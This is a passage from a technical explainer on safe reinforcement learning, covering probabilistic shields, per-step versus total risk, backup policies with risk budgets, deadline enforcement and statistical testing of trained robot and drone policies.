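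The horizon keeps tiny risks per step from adding up to near certainty, as they did for the robot on the ledge. If the delivery robot's short route counts as one action, its risk is 0.05, so a shield with ε = 0.05 permits it and one with ε = 0.03 blocks it.

Könighofer and colleagues tested three thresholds on a drone that had to deliver a package in a windy area with buildings. The wind had a 5% chance of displacing the drone in each cell, and the horizon was 20 steps.

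| Shield | Route the agent learned | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | Shortest and narrowest, with a relatively high crash risk | Lower than with ε = 0.03 or 0.05 |
| ε = 0.05 or 0.03 | Between the buildings, but slightly further from the walls | Highest, and learned fastest |
| ε = 0 | All the way around the buildings | Lower than with ε = 0.03 or 0.05 |

Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes during training, and every shield led to fewer crashes than training without one. The researchers show the crashes as curves and give no totals. In this environment, a moderate shield improved both safety and performance, probably because crashes reduced reward and the shield kept the agent from wasting time on routes where they were common. A strict shield made the drone even safer but forced it to take a detour.

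### Risk per step and risk in total

The threshold ε does not limit the drone's overall crash rate, as Könighofer and colleagues show with an example. An agent makes four moves, each time choosing either action A, which is safe, or action B, which fails with probability 0.1. The total risk over the four moves should be at most 0.1.

At the first move, the shield permits B because the agent could choose A from then on, which would keep the total risk at 0.1. If the agent survives, the shield repeats the calculation at the second move and permits B again, since the calculation leaves out risks the agent has already taken. An agent that always chooses B fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34, more than three times the limit.

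One stricter rule is to permit B only if the agent hasn't used it before. This keeps the total risk within the limit, but the shield has to remember past risks, and such rules tend to be cautious and hard to compute. Könighofer and colleagues add that these rules penalise the agent even for risks that turned out well. Another rule is never to permit B, which works here but in other environments can block every action even though safe policies exist. The researchers prefer the original rule despite its flaw.

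*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) proves that no shield can both keep the total risk within a limit and leave every safe policy unchanged. Suppose a fair coin sends an agent to one of two rooms. Each room has a safe action and a fatal one, and the limit on the total risk is 0.5. A policy that chooses the fatal action only in the first room is within the limit, and so is a policy that chooses it only in the second. A policy that chooses it in both rooms always kills the agent. When the agent is in the first room, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the second. To keep the risk within the limit, the shield must therefore interfere with at least one of the two acceptable policies.

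Heck and colleagues examine several compromises:

- An optimistic shield assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible in all the situations that didn't arise. It adds up the extra risk the agent has taken and, once this exceeds the limit, permits only the safest actions. In experiments it blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, but it doesn't guarantee the limit on total risk.
- A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about those other situations, and permits a risky action only after the agent has behaved safely enough. It guarantees the limit, but in the experiments it permitted no more than a worst-case shield.
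- A "saturated" shield guarantees the limit and permits so much that it could not permit any further policy without breaking it. In the two-room example, it could permit the fatal action in the first room and block it in the second.

No known algorithm computes a saturated shield directly. Heck and colleagues build toward one gradually, adding permissions for particular histories from a log or while the agent is running. The resulting shields are safe at every stage and permit significantly more than the pessimistic shield, but they may need a very large set of histories.

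*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds safety information to the agent's state and shields the enlarged environment. The agent stays within the safety limit throughout training and can still learn the best policy that the limit allows. The method requires knowing the probabilities of all safety-relevant transitions.

### Incomplete and wrong models

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume that the engineer knows which transitions are possible but not how probable they are. Their software estimates the probabilities and updates the shield while the agent trains. An estimate can be an interval. If an action's estimated risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a "robust" shield uses the upper end and blocks the action, while an "optimistic" shield uses the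 lower end and permits it.

A robust shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show an action is acceptable. Suppose the delivery robot has crashed on 5 of 100 trips on the short route, and the limit is 10%. By Hoeffding's inequality, a 95% interval for the crash risk runs from 0 to about 19%, so a robust shield blocks the route and the robot learns nothing more about it. If the true risk is 5%, lowering the upper end to 10% would take about 740 trips and 37 crashes. An optimistic shield would permit those trips, but it would also permit them if the true risk were 15%. Brorholt and colleagues' shields also don't account for past risk, so they don't limit the total risk.

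A shield's guarantee depends on an accurate model. If the model puts the short route's crash risk at 0.02 when the true risk is 0.05, a shield with ε = 0.03 will permit that route, and the robot will crash on 5% of its trips. The shield also depends on correct labels. Könighofer and colleagues note that it can keep the drone out of states marked "collision" but can't make a vision system recognise an obstacle. When a monitor detects a false assumption, software can repair the specification behind the shield, as described in the section on feedback.

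A more basic limit is that a shield can't ensure a liveness property without a further assumption, such as that the agent keeps trying random actions and so eventually finds the goal. A shield can stop a drone from draining its battery before it arrives, because that would make delivery impossible, but it can't make the drone set off. A worst-case shield that protects the possibility of delivery can even prevent delivery. Either of the delivery robot's routes can fail for good, so the shield blocks both and the robot waits forever.

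### Starting from a safe controller

Engineers often have a controller that is safe but slow. Krasowski, Akella and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications*, improve such a controller without a shield's forward calculations. They need to be able to run the system or a simulator many times, and its behaviour must not change between runs. The procedure has three steps:

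1. Verify. Add random disturbances of limited size to the controller's commands and check N runs against an STL safety formula. If all are safe, enlarge the disturbances and check again, until a check fails. Keep the largest range that passed.
2. Learn. Train an agent that may change the controller's commands only within this range. The reward measures performance alone.
3. Verify again. Check N runs of the trained agent.

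The final check is necessary because the agent chooses its changes deliberately, whereas the first check covered only random ones. If all N runs are safe, the probability of a safe run is at least 1 − ε, with confidence

1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ.

For N = 50 and ε = 0.05, this means at least 95% safety with 92.3% confidence.

In the test, a wheeled robot had to reach a goal. Whenever a moving obstacle was ahead and on course to come within 0.4 metres during the next second, the robot had to turn in a prescribed direction to avoid it. All 50 runs of the trained agent were safe. Its average score, which rewarded getting close to the goal quickly, was 0.78 over 200 runs, compared with 0.76 for the original controller. The gain was small, but the agent could change the speed by only 2 millimetres per second and the turning rate by 0.01 radians per second. The researchers also ran the agent on a real robot.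 Under their guarantee, one run in 20 could still be unsafe, which would be far too many for most robots that work near people.

The first check doesn't strictly cover the agent during training, either. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, close this gap by limiting how far the new policy may differ from a tested one. Their base policy must choose actions at random to some extent. In every state, the new policy may give each action at most α times the probability density that the base policy gives it. The environment is the same for both policies, so any particular run of T steps is at most αᵀ times as likely under the new policy. Adding up all the runs that violate the formula gives

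violation probability of the new policy ≤ ε_base × αᵀ,

where ε_base is a bound for the base policy. The method needs no model of the environment, and the bound holds for every policy the agent uses in training.

The bound grows exponentially with T, the number of steps in a run. Cloete and colleagues tested a simulated robot that had to reach a goal and avoid a hazard. They estimated ε_base = 0.009 from about 10,000 runs of the base policy. To keep T small, they had the robot choose actions only a tenth as often as usual, which let them limit runs to 21 steps. With α = 1.12, the bound was already about 0.1, and the robot reached the goal only 2.1% sooner. With α = 1.25, the bound was about 1, which is uninformative. For runs of 1,000 steps, keeping the bound within ten times ε_base would require an α of at most about 1.0023.

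The policies were much safer in practice than the bound suggested. When the agent trained under the limit, tests of 1,000 runs put its violation probability at no more than about 0.025, even with α = 100, and it reached the goal 14.3% sooner than the base policy. The base policy's figure was also about 0.025 in a test of this size but 0.009 in a larger one, so the 0.025 may largely reflect the smaller number of runs. When the researchers instead forced a policy trained without regard for the hazard to stay within α = 100, it was 19.3% faster than the base policy but violated the formula far more often.

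### A backup policy and a risk budget

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains a task policy and a backup policy together. It covers "regular" safety properties, which are those whose violations a finite automaton can detect. These include every LTL safety formula. The task policy learns from the reward, while the backup policy learns to minimise the probability of ever reaching the automaton's violating state.

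Before each action, the method estimates the probability of a violation if the agent takes the action and then follows the backup policy forever. If this probability is below the budget for that step, the agent takes the action; otherwise, the backup policy acts. The budgets for all steps add up to at most ε, the permitted total. This avoids the 34% problem, but an even split is too restrictive. If ε is 0.1 and there are four moves, each gets 0.025, so the agent can never choose action B, although using it once would have been acceptable. Goodall and Belardinelli also describe keeping a running balance and deducting only the immediate risk of each action.

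According to the paper's main theorem, the total risk stays within ε if the budgets add up to at most ε and the backup policy's own risk from the start is below ε. This isn't quite right, because the proof omits the risks that the agent takes while the backup policy is acting. Suppose the first of four moves has an unavoidable risk of 0.09, and at each later move the task policy proposes an action with a risk of 0.02. With a budget of 0.025 for each move, the backup policy makes the first move and the task policy makes the other three. The conditions hold for ε = 0.1, but the total risk is 1 − 0.91 × 0.98³ ≈ 0.14. A safe bound is the backup policy's risk from the start plus the sum of the budgets. The theorem is therefore sound where the backup policy has essentially no risk.

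How early the guarantee applies depends on what the engineer knows. If the transition probabilities are known, it applies from the first step of training. If the agent has to estimate them, it must first try every action in every state many times, and there must be a known horizon H within which dangerous actions become apparent. Leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, the number of tries is the number of states times (H/ε′)², where ε′ is smaller than the budget for one step. With H = 20 and a total budget of 0.05 spread over 100 steps, that is more than 1.6 billion times the number of states. A third mode learns the risks directly, without a model, but its guarantee holds only in the limit.

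The researchers compared the mode with known probabilities to the 2025 method that enlarges the agent's state, which they call ProbShield.

| Environment | Required safety | RECREG: return / safety | ProbShield: return / safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | −21.4 / 0.951 | −26.0 / 0.990 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.00 / 1.000 | 0.93 / 0.978 |
| Coloured bombs | 0.99 | 26.3 / 0.997 | 19.0 / 0.985 |
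| Small Pac-Man | 0.99 | 0.995 / 0.997 | 0.966 / 0.993 |

RECREG earned more reward in all four. In theory, ProbShield can find the best policy within the limit, but it gives the agent many more actions to choose from, which makes learning harder. Each method fell slightly below the required safety once, by about as much as measurement error could explain. When the probabilities were unknown, RECREG also met the requirement by the end of training in almost all the small environments, but it sometimes missed it in larger ones.

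A neural-network version of RECREG played Seaquest, the submarine game from the section on feedback. One rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. RECREG earned more reward than the other methods and rarely broke the rules. Its safety guarantee in this game depends on a learned model being accurate, and nobody has proved that it is.

If the engineer knows the dynamics exactly and they contain no randomness, a backup policy can strictly guarantee safety. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) begin with a small region where a simple controller is certain to keep the system safe. They train a backup policy to return to this region quickly. At each moment, software simulates the backup policy and restricts the agent to actions that keep a safe return possible. The backup policy needs no separate proof, because the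 simulation checks whether it works from the current state. In simulated lane keeping and quadrotor flight, with up to ten state variables, the agents were safe in 100% of tests and performed better than every baseline.

### Enforcing deadlines

A shield can enforce "recharge within 90 steps", which is a safety property, but not "eventually recharge". In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026) enforce deadlines like this for STL tasks with moving targets. The agent can move in any direction up to a maximum speed. It is given the maximum speeds of the targets and any disturbance, but not the targets' future paths.

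For each deadline, the method calculates the time left minus the longest time the journey could take. Suppose a robot has 20 seconds to reach a charger that is 30 metres away and can move at up to 1 metre per second. In the worst case, the charger moves directly away the whole time, and the robot has to cover 50 metres. If the robot drives at 3 metres per second and a headwind can slow it by 0.5 metres per second, the journey could take all 20 seconds. The robot has no time to spare, so the method makes the smallest change to the agent's command that keeps the robot on schedule. When there is time to spare, the method leaves the command unchanged.

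If the motors are too weak to make the change that the method requires, the method relaxes the condition by some amount r, and the robot arrives at most r/k time steps late, where k is a constant in the controller. Because r depends on what happens during the run, the bound doesn't give a specific limit on lateness before training.

In the first test, the agent had to visit one of two moving chargers at least once in every 90 steps. It met this requirement at a rate of 99.56% over all of training. In the second, it had to reach two randomly moving targets in set time windows, stay at each for 10 steps and keep recharging. It met these requirements at a rate of 95.2%. Most failures were late arrivals. In both tests, the agent earned less reward than an unconstrained agent because it had to keep leaving the area where it earned the most.

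### Testing a finished policy

An engineer can also treat the trained policy as a black box and count its failures. If a policy fails on a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing no failure in N independent runs is (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 0.001 and N = 3,000, this is just under 5%. So if 3,000 runs produce no failure, the engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. In general, the 95% confidence bound after N runs without a failure is about 3/N. Krasowski and colleagues use the same calculation with fewer runs.

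The test is still useful when a few runs fail, and Cloete and colleagues give a formula for the resulting bound. One failure in 3,000 runs raises the bound on the probability of failure to about 0.16%, and three raise it to about 0.26%.

Verifying that failures are rare takes many test runs. The robot in the previous section needed a 0.99999 chance of staying safe for each 1,000 steps to have a 99% chance of staying safe for a million. Confirming that would take about 300,000 runs of 1,000 steps without a failure. This might be feasible in a simulator, but the result would then apply to the simulated robot rather than the real one.

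The bound applies only to the conditions and length of the tested runs. If the delivery robot passes 3,000 runs of 20 steps on a dry floor, the bound doesn't cover a wet floor or anything after step 20. The policy must also stay fixed, since further training produces a new policy that has to be tested separately.

Testing many policies and choosing the best also weakens the result. Suppose a team tests 20 policies that each fail on 0.1% of runs. The chance that at least one completes 3,000 runs without failing is about 64%, and the team might then present that policy as better than the rest. The team should test its chosen policy again on fresh runs. The test should count deliveries as well as crashes, because otherwise a robot that waits forever would pass.
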